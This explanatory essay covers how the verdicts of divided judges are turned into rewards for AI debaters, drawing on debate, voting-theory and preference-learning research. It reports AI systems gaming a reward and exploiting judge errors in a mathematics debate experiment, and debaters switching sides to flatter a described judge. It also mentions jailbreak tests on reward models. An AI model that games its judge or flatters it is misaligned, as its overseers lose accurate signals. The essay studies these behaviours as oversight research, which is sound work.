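# How to combine disagreeing judges' verdicts into a reward for AI debaters

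## What is an AI debater rewarded for, and why does it matter which judges decide?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people find hard to judge without help. Two AI models, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a third AI model. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict on which side won. Training then adjusts the debaters to argue more like the winner.

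Most of the experiments since then concern questions with a right answer, such as a mathematics problem. Contested moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, and a panel of judges who read the same debate will often split. Whoever runs the training must then pick an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the panel's verdicts into a single reward, and the debaters learn to do whatever earns a high reward under that rule.

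### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a number, the reward, for each one. Over many repetitions, an algorithm changes the model's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. In debate, the reward comes from the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) stresses that debaters learn only to win and have no motive to be truthful apart from the judge's decisions. It describes debate as an amplifier: debates may become less biased if the judge corrects a bias once someone points it out, but worse if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed.

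Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in this way at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) One debater, Alice, writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem. The other, Bob, is the same model under different instructions, and writes a critique arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to one, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

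When the researchers trained Alice alone against the same judge, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob as an opponent, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on the true answers. Bob, the critic, needed a word limit, because without one Bob turned to judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

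In this experiment, the eight votes are samples from one judge, and averaging them smooths out that judge's randomness. If eight people with different moral views voted, the same calculation would instead weigh one group's views against another's.

### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to decide most debates. Such a model learns from human judgments to predict the score a person would give.

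In the standard illustration, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem or know the solution, because each debater had a reason to find the weak point in the other's case. The exchange also leaves out nearly everything else that could be said about Alaska and Bali. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best line, one short exchange is evidence of how the full argument would go, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better.

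All of this depends on the paper's premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the premise holds, the authors hope that honesty is the best strategy at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. They treat the premise as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

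"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from the theory of computation and a small experiment. In the analogy, a judge who can only carry out quick checks, and who sees a single proposed answer, can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length and is widely believed to be much larger than NP. In the experiment, an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. Those debaters were search procedures with full access to the judge, so the result is evidence about how the game rewards honesty, but little evidence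 about whether training would find honest play.

A premise about lies fits a question about a digit or a passport better than a moral question. Two people can disagree about whether the law should permit assisted dying even if both are sincere and have every fact right. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether arguments could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", but this assumes that some sentiments are wrong. OpenAI's companion summary for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), listed debates over value-laden questions with biased judges among the things still to test.

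The later theory has the same gap. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. It contrasts debates about algebra, where the winner is easy to identify, with debates about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, where a misleading argument might win. The error measure applies to the immigration debate only if that question has a true answer.

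### Who picks the side, and what the debate is for

In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose what to argue and may even argue for the same answer, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides anyway, because if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty must be the better strategy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a training run in which the models had to defend the right answer exactly half the time.

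Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their "open" debates, one debater argues for the answer it would have given unprompted. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often than when a single AI adviser argued for its own choice with no opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models also chose their sides, this time on subjective questions. Researchers then tested whether the models would switch to flattering a judge persona with opposing views.

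Whether a debater chooses its side or is assigned one matters a lot when the judges are divided. A debater that can choose may learn to pick whichever conclusion the larger group of judges already favours, so the reward shapes its conclusion as well as its argument. If the side is assigned, the reward can only change how the debater argues.

A second distinction is what happens after the verdict. Many debate experiments train no models and only test whether a debate between finished models helps the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with claims about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI advocate did not help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) also studies debate as an aid to human evaluators, whose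 own beliefs can impair their judgment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) falls between helping a judge and training a model, because it tested whether debate gives better labels for later training. On code and logic problems, debate did so only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers caution against assuming that this carries over to fuzzier questions.

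When a debate only informs a judge, the aggregation rule affects one decision and leaves the arguments unchanged. In training, the rule also changes how the debaters argue in the next round. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the mathematics experiment described above, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that once training ends, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The model that gives this answer still has the habits it learned from the reward.

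### Error around an answer, or a difference in values

Judges also disagree about factual questions, where disagreement is less troubling. If an answer exists, each verdict is an imperfect measurement of it, and more measurements help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a classic result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. With three such judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The reverse also holds, so if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

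Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning about training in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a UK AI Security Institute paper that outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. They write that random mistakes by judges "should wash out over the course of training", so only systematic mistakes need attention. They confine the argument to questions about AI research and explicitly exclude questions that involve value judgements.

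Machine learning researchers met the same problem earlier, when they paid people to label data. They usually assumed that each item had one correct label and removed disagreement by taking the majority. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how that assumption came into doubt. It cites work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, which would not happen if it were random error. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a taxonomy that separates genuinely subjective disagreement from noise, which has causes such as careless work or missing information. Confusing the two matters because statistical models that treat consensus as correct can discard valid judgments from minority groups, as *NUTMEG* (2025) warns.

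Moral questions give the strongest reason to expect subjective disagreement. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects that people would still disagree about which actions are good even if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. If that is right, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of how the population is divided but doesn't converge on one answer. If 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, ten thousand judges will split roughly 60 to 40.

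In practice, judges who split over assisted dying may differ about values, but some will also have misread the argument or hold false beliefs about what happens in countries that allow it. A philosopher who thinks moral questions have correct answers would add that one side is mistaken about the moral question itself. Nobody can tell from a verdict alone which of these explains it, or check without an answer key.

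### Three arguments before one panel

The following example illustrates the choice of rule. Its numbers are invented because no published experiment appears to have trained debaters on a reward computed from opposed groups of judges.

A panel of 100 judges hears debates on whether the law should allow assisted dying. Sixty judges belong to group 1, most of whom think people have the right to end their own lives. Forty belong to group 2, most of whom reject that right. The debater must argue for allowing assisted dying and can use one of three arguments. Argument P, which pleases the majority, starts from the right to end one's own life and treats the matter as settled. Argument Q, the cross-group argument, appeals to the relief of suffering and describes safeguards against pressure on the patient, which members of both groups care about. Argument R, the cautious one, defends only a very narrow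 exception and hedges every claim, so few judges feel strongly about it either way. The acceptance rate is the share of a group's judges who side with the debater after reading the argument.

| Argument | Votes in group 1 (of 60) | Votes in group 2 (of 40) | Acceptance rate, group 1 | Acceptance rate, group 2 | All votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pleases the majority) | 57 | 4 | 95% | 10% | 61 |
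| Q (cross-group) | 36 | 23 | 60% | 57.5% | 59 |
| R (cautious) | 31 | 21 | 51.7% | 52.5% | 52 |

Of the three arguments training could favour, R is the easiest to rule out, because Q does better in both groups. R's only advantage is that its acceptance rates in the two groups are closer, less than one percentage point apart compared with 2.5 points for Q. A rule based only on equal treatment of the groups would therefore choose R, even though both groups find Q more convincing.

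P and Q are harder to rank. A debater that switches from Q to P gains 21 judges in group 1 and loses 19 in group 2, so a reward equal to the share of all votes favours P by two votes. That outcome is defensible, because each judge counts once and P persuades more of them. Anyone who prefers Q has to explain to group 1 why its 21 extra votes should matter less than the 19 lost in group 2. The case for Q is that it won a majority in both groups, while P failed to persuade 36 of the 40 judges in group 2. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives some support to that view when it advises a system facing a question that divides people to choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or else to leave the matter to further human deliberation. But that advice is about actions, and an argument that most judges in both groups accept can still be a bad one.

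## What does a debater learn when the majority or the average judge decides?

The simplest way to turn a panel's verdicts into a reward is to count them. Under a majority reward, a debater gets 1 if more than half of the judges side with it, 0 if fewer than half do, and 0.5 for a tie. Under an average-vote reward, it gets the share of judges who side with it. In both cases the opponent gets 1 minus the debater's reward, so the game is constant-sum. Kenton and colleagues used an average-vote reward in their mathematics debates.

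The same debater always wins under both rules, but the rules differ in how much more they reward a win with 61 votes than a win with 52. The rewards for the three assisted-dying arguments, with the panel of 100 judges, are as follows.

| Argument | Votes (of 100) | Majority reward | Average-vote reward | Average-vote reward minus the mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pleases the majority) | 61 | 1 | 0.61 | +0.037 |
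| Q (cross-group) | 59 | 1 | 0.59 | +0.017 |
| R (cautious) | 52 | 1 | 0.52 | −0.053 |

### From a reward to a change in the debater

The last column matters because many current training methods compare a model's attempts with one another. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes how these methods work. The model answers the same prompt several times, each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each one to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The most common of these methods, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards any group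 whose standard deviation is zero.

Debate training can produce such groups. Kenton and colleagues, whose algorithm is proprietary, picked a random turn in each debate, had the model write several alternatives for it, and played each one out to a verdict. Suppose the alternatives are P, Q and R.

Under the majority reward, all three earn 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0. Bay and Yearick call this a silent group, and it leaves the model unchanged. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial answers with a reward of 0 to such a group. The real answers then score above the mean, but all by the same amount, so training would make P, Q and R more likely without favouring any of them over the others.

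Silent groups become common once a debater wins reliably. If 95% of its arguments win a majority, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that about 66% of groups of eight are silent. A debater on the popular side therefore learns to win more than half of the votes but little beyond that. It also has no reason to keep the minority's support. For example, argument P could lose all four of its supporters in group 2 and still earn a reward of 1.

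Under the average-vote reward, P and Q both start above the mean, so training makes them more likely and R less likely. Once R is rare, most comparisons are between P and Q. In a group with one of each, the mean is 0.60, and Q is now below it. With exact rewards and enough training, P replaces Q.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count for more. When a group has only two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026), so a two-vote lead produces as large an update as a sixty-vote lead.

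### Small panels

Few developers could afford 100 judges for every argument. Suppose instead that eight judges read each argument, drawn at random from a large population with the same mix of views. The standard error of the average vote would be about 0.17 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 8), while the gap between P and Q is 0.02. With a separate panel for each argument, P would outscore Q about 43% of the time, Q would outscore P about 37% of the time, and otherwise they would tie. Each argument would need roughly 4,800 judges for the gap to be twice its standard error.

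This noise slows the drift towards P but does not stop it, because P still comes out ahead more often than Q. The majority reward is also no longer indifferent when it comes from a few randomly chosen judges, and it too favours P. Over many panels of eight, P would earn a majority reward of 0.73 on average, Q 0.69 and R 0.54.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured a similar kind of noise when training models to recommend films in response to Reddit requests. An average of 5.3 people had replied to each request, mostly with different titles. The existing method rewarded a list of recommendations for matching one reply picked at random, and that random pick accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. The researchers prove that averaging the reward over everyone who replied reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected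 value, as long as the scale of the advantages stays fixed. By the same reasoning, a larger panel would teach a debater the same preference for P with less noise.

Li and colleagues also found a risk in combining averaged rewards with GRPO's division. In the worst case, a title that one of 40 people suggested receives the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested. One of their training runs with averaged rewards diverged, but another run that controlled the length of the model's lists more tightly did not.

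The panel's makeup matters as well as its size. If the same eight judges read both arguments, with five from group 1 and three from group 2, P can expect 5.05 votes and Q 4.73. With four judges from each group, P can expect 4.2 votes and Q 4.7. On the full panel, P leads only if group 1 makes up more than 57.6% of the judges. With 57 judges from group 1 instead of 60, Q would lead by about half a vote. The average-vote reward therefore doesn't always favour arguments that please the majority. It favours P on this panel because group 1 is large enough, and recruiting a slightly different mix of judges would have produced a debater that argues differently.

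### When the debater knows its judge

So far the debater has had to argue for allowing assisted dying. If it can choose its side, and the judges lean 60 to 40 and vote as they lean, it earns 0.6 for arguing the popular side and 0.4 for the unpopular one. That gap is ten times the one between P and Q, so the debater should learn which side to pick much sooner than which of the two arguments to use.

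*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing models adapt their side to the judge. The researchers started with 300 questions that have no answer key: 200 moral scenarios from a dataset called MoralChoice, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find each model's prior belief, the researchers asked every question five times, took the most frequent answer, and checked it against reworded versions of the question. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.

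Each model then chose a side to defend, with the goal of convincing the judge. In one condition, the prompt described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own answer. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, the prompt described the judge as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the judge.

The models rarely departed from their earlier answers when they had no description of the judge. When they had one, they frequently switched to the side the judge would favor. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) and appeared in debates and in consultancies, where a single model tries to persuade the judge without an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

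The hostile judge was fictional, however. The model that actually judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not given the description and was instructed to stay objective. The experiment shows that debaters try to please a judge they know something about, but it can't show whether doing so wins more debates.

Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and every model debated every other. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 won 69% of its debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were +110.7 for o3, +12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings, so a training run that did not balance the speaking order would reward debaters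 for going second.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they originally favoured. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the pattern held in training, it would discourage flattery, because a debater that switched sides to please the judge would argue less persuasively.

Another plausible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to share the debaters' moral views. The side a debater believed in would then win more often, however well the debater argued. When different debaters repeated a debate on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions, but they did not measure those beliefs.

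In a separate test of argument quality, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. It rated the arguments against the debater's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose them as the less aggressive argument only 46.4% of the time, a small but significant difference. The debaters nevertheless won more often when they argued for the side they believed in. Rewarding wins and rewarding argument quality could therefore push training in different directions, although both measurements rest on the opinions of AI judges.

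Carro and colleagues trained no models, yet their debaters adapted to a description of the judge. Nobody has measured how much training with a majority or average-vote reward would strengthen this tendency. Debaters in training would not need a description of the judges, because they could learn from the rewards which side tends to win on which kind of question.

### Why fair counting leads back to the majority

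Someone who prefers Q might look for a better way to count the votes. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that there is very little room for one. May's theorem concerns rules that take votes on two options and return a winner or a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists four conditions:

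- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain).
- The result stays the same if voters exchange their votes with one another (anonymity).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or winning and a voter moves towards it while the others stay put, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four of May's conditions. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives the proof. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, the result must be a tie, because switching every vote would leave the numbers unchanged but, by neutrality, reverse the result. Starting from a tie, positive responsiveness gives the win to whichever side gains a vote, and further gains cannot take it away. So the side with more votes always wins.

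The theorem settles who wins but not how large the reward should be, so the average-vote reward can differ from the majority reward even though they agree about every winner. Anonymity makes the reward depend only on the vote total. As long as extra votes never reduce the reward, P with 61 votes therefore can't earn less than Q with 59. This would still be true if the vote share were squared or if a debater needed 60% of the votes to earn a reward, in which case P would be rewarded and Q would not.

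There is also a positive case for majority rule. Suppose each judge gains 1 when the result matches their vote and 0 otherwise. Majority rule then gives the largest total gain and leaves the fewest judges on the losing side, according to the encyclopedia. This argument assumes that every judge has the same amount at stake. If the stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake gives the largest total, a result the encyclopedia credits to Brighouse and Fleurbaey.

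Weighting votes by stakes, one example of a richer verdict, could reverse the order of P and Q. If each judge in group 2 had about 11% more at stake than each judge in group 1, the 19 judges that P loses in group 2 would outweigh the 21 it gains in group 1. A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how much a judge has at stake, so judges would have to report it, and a judge who wanted more influence could exaggerate.

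Group labels offer a more direct way to reward cross-group persuasion, but using them requires giving up anonymity. Giving up anonymity need not privilege any judge. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) shows this with nine voters in three counties (voters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). Each county picks an option by majority, and the option with more counties wins. If voters 1 to 5 choose A and voters 6 to 9 choose B, A wins two counties. If voters 5 and 9 then exchange votes, A still leads five to four, but B wins two counties. The rule breaks anonymity, yet every voter has the same role, because the counties are interchangeable and so are the voters within each one.

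That defence is weaker for groups of 60 and 40. One judge changes the acceptance rate by 2.5 percentage points in group 2 but by only 1.7 in group 1, so a reward based on the two rates gives each member of the smaller group more influence. Rules of this kind can also let a minority win. Bartholdi and colleagues note that the winning side under the county system may need only about a quarter of the voters.

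A voting rule can keep anonymity and neutrality by accepting more ties. Suppose a side needs 80 of the 100 votes to win, and anything less is a draw. No debater could then win without at least 20 of the 40 judges in group 2 and 40 of the 60 in group 1. Positive responsiveness fails, because one changed vote usually leaves a draw as a draw. In this example, P, Q and R would all end in draws, so the debater would again learn nothing from comparing them. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary mathematics debates, and the results were no better than training without an opponent. Those debates had right answers and a single judge, so they are weak evidence about a divided panel.

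May's theorem also stops applying once judges compare more than two options. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow as observing that many rules then satisfy all of May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, and adding up the ranks that each voter gives to the options. A developer whose judges ranked P, Q and R against each other could therefore require a rule that treats every judge and every argument alike, and still have several rules to choose from.

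## What does the full distribution of verdicts reveal that the average hides?

Argument P wins 61 votes and argument Q wins 59, but these similar totals don't show that the two groups of judges accept P at very different rates and Q at nearly the same rate. One way to measure this is to split the variance of the votes into a part from the gap between the groups' acceptance rates and a part from disagreement inside each group. For P, the variance of the votes is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. The gap between the groups contributes 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.61)² + 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.61)², or 0.173, which is 73% of the total. For Q, the gap contributes less than 0.1%. Someone who knew each judge's group could guess 93 of the 100 votes on P correctly, but only 59 of the votes on Q, which is no better than guessing "yes" every time.

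That calculation needs group labels, which a developer may not have. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous yes-or-no votes determine the vote share but, unless the vote is unanimous, not the amount of lasting disagreement or the share of judges without an opinion. Q's 59% could come from a panel where 59 judges firmly accept the argument and 41 firmly reject it, or from one where every judge is torn and would accept Q 59 times out of 100. It could also come from a panel where 18 judges accept Q and the other 82 have no opinion but have to vote anyway, and half of them happen to accept it. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases.

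### Asking each judge a second question

A developer can tell these panels apart by asking the same judges twice. On any of the three, two different judges disagree about 48% of the time (2 × 0.59 × 0.41). If the judges have firm views, they never contradict their own earlier verdicts. If they are all torn, they contradict themselves 48% of the time, as often as they contradict each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the rate at which judges contradict each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance across judges of each judge's average verdict (counting a yes as +1 and a no as −1). Letting judges abstain reveals the 82 without an opinion. In simulations with matched vote shares, a rule given only anonymous votes did little better than chance at choosing whether to average out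 the disagreement, personalise the output or ask further questions. A rule given both repeat verdicts and abstentions reliably chose correctly.

The formula assumes that only a judge's underlying view links their first and second verdicts. People who remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency will look more settled than they are. AI judges don't have this problem if they cast each vote with no memory of the earlier ones, as they did for the eight votes per solution in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates.

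Repeating the question to the same judges shows whether a split is stable but not who is on each side. If every judge has a firm view of both P and Q, the repeats give nearly the same result for both arguments. Group labels can distinguish P from Q, as can judge identities that link verdicts across many debates and show the same people repeatedly rejecting appeals to rights. A few labelled judges can be enough. With five judges from group 1 and three from group 2, the expected gap between the groups on P is more than four times its standard error, although eight votes are far too few to show that P has a higher average than Q.

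The same limit applies to a reward meant to reflect how evenly an argument's appeal is spread. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but an egalitarian objective such as Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, ranks the first higher (for a pair of people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell which response such an objective should favour, but one is not, because a population split between strong opposing preferences produces the same even vote as an indifferent one.

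*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result, and its counterexample carries over easily to debates. In one population, half the judges like appeals to autonomy, half dislike them equally strongly, and nobody cares about appeals to the cost of care. In the other, the judges divide over cost in the same way and nobody cares about autonomy. If each judge compares an argument that makes both appeals with one that makes neither, both populations split evenly. They also split evenly between an argument that appeals only to autonomy and one that appeals only to cost. The populations look different only when the same judge answers both questions. Judges divided over autonomy pick the first argument both times or the second both times, while judges divided over cost pick the first argument in one comparison and the second in the other.

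The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, and that the researcher can find pairs of texts that differ in any chosen direction. Under those conditions, one comparison per person identifies the average preference, and two identify the entire distribution. A single graded question, such as whether the person strongly prefers one option, also identifies the distribution for almost any definition of "strongly". In debate training, the developer can't choose the pairs freely because the debaters write the arguments. Nobody knows whether moral judgments have this linear form, either. Still, asking judges how strongly they side with the winner takes little extra effort, since they have already read the debate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related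 work that recommends three-way answers for the same reason.

If we don't assume that all preferences are equally strong, we sometimes can't learn even the average from comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this with two options in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Half the people choose B in both populations, so even unlimited comparisons can't show whether B is better or worse than A on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about anonymous preference data.

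### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's answers would train the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few students who need them. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, and they prove that these scores rank responses by their Borda count.

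Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a normal distribution. When an annotator prefers response a to response b, the training loss is

−log Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer a. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. The model can therefore account for a divided vote by widening the distributions, and it doesn't have to bring the means together.

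The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that a beats b, with a tie counting as half. Unlike a normal curve, this version can represent two separate camps of judges.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, the paper adapts r², the share of variance explained, from regression. It divides the variance of the responses' mean scores by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each response's score distribution. A value near 1 means that the text accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, while a lower value suggests that something outside the text also matters.

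In the first test, which was synthetic, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, a hidden coin flip set the utility to either twice the number or zero, so the average still equalled the number. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8. The ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count rather than the true averages.

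The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. The researchers fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B, hiding which criterion applied to each comparison. They then had each model score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the model scored the harmful response above the safe one. To guard against responses that are helpful but harmful, the researchers also scored responses by the 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

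| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

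For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the missing criterion. However, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one against jailbreaks until the researchers scored responses by the low quantile.

This is only indirect evidence about judges with different moral views, because the conflict was between two sets of instructions and the researchers had to strengthen it. The prompts originally revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. They also compared scores only for existing responses and did not use the scores to train a chatbot. A low quantile suits jailbreaks because an unsafe response should lose however helpful it is, but on a moral question it's much less obvious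 that the most hostile 1% of judges should have a veto.

### Soft labels and later models

Training on soft labels is a simpler way to keep some of the disagreement. If 61 of 100 judges side with a debater, the training target is 0.61, whereas a majority label would be 1. An ordinary reward model can use this target directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning scores into choice probabilities, the best-fitting score difference for a vote share of p is log(p / (1 − p)). Against the same opponent, this is 0.45 for P and 0.36 for Q.

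Soft labels record how closely the judges were split, but not how strongly each judge preferred one argument. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference between two scores. The same small difference could mean that everyone finds one argument slightly better, or that most people find it much better and the rest find it much worse. A debater rewarded by such a model would learn roughly what it learns from the average vote, so with this panel the debater would still prefer P.

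Fang and colleagues also found a flaw in the mean-and-variance approach. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the training data can't determine the absolute size of a standard deviation. Neither change affects which of two arguments has the higher low-quantile score, so the flaw matters more for using the standard deviation to measure disagreement than for ranking arguments.

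Debates make the problem worse because each one compares only two arguments. The verdicts on a single pair determine only one number, the ratio inside Φ, and can't show which argument has the wider distribution. Comparing three arguments in every pairing gives three ratios, but there are four unknowns even after choosing a zero point and a unit. Estimating the widths therefore takes at least four arguments, or a model that generalises well from other debates.

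The proposed remedy adds two rough labels that record whether a response clears a low bar and a high bar of quality. With both bars fixed, the mean and standard deviation can be determined uniquely. Fang and colleagues obtained these labels from other reward models and from AI judges, and their method beat the alternatives on four datasets where annotators often disagreed. A debate panel could supply similar labels if judges said whether each argument was at least acceptable and whether it was excellent.

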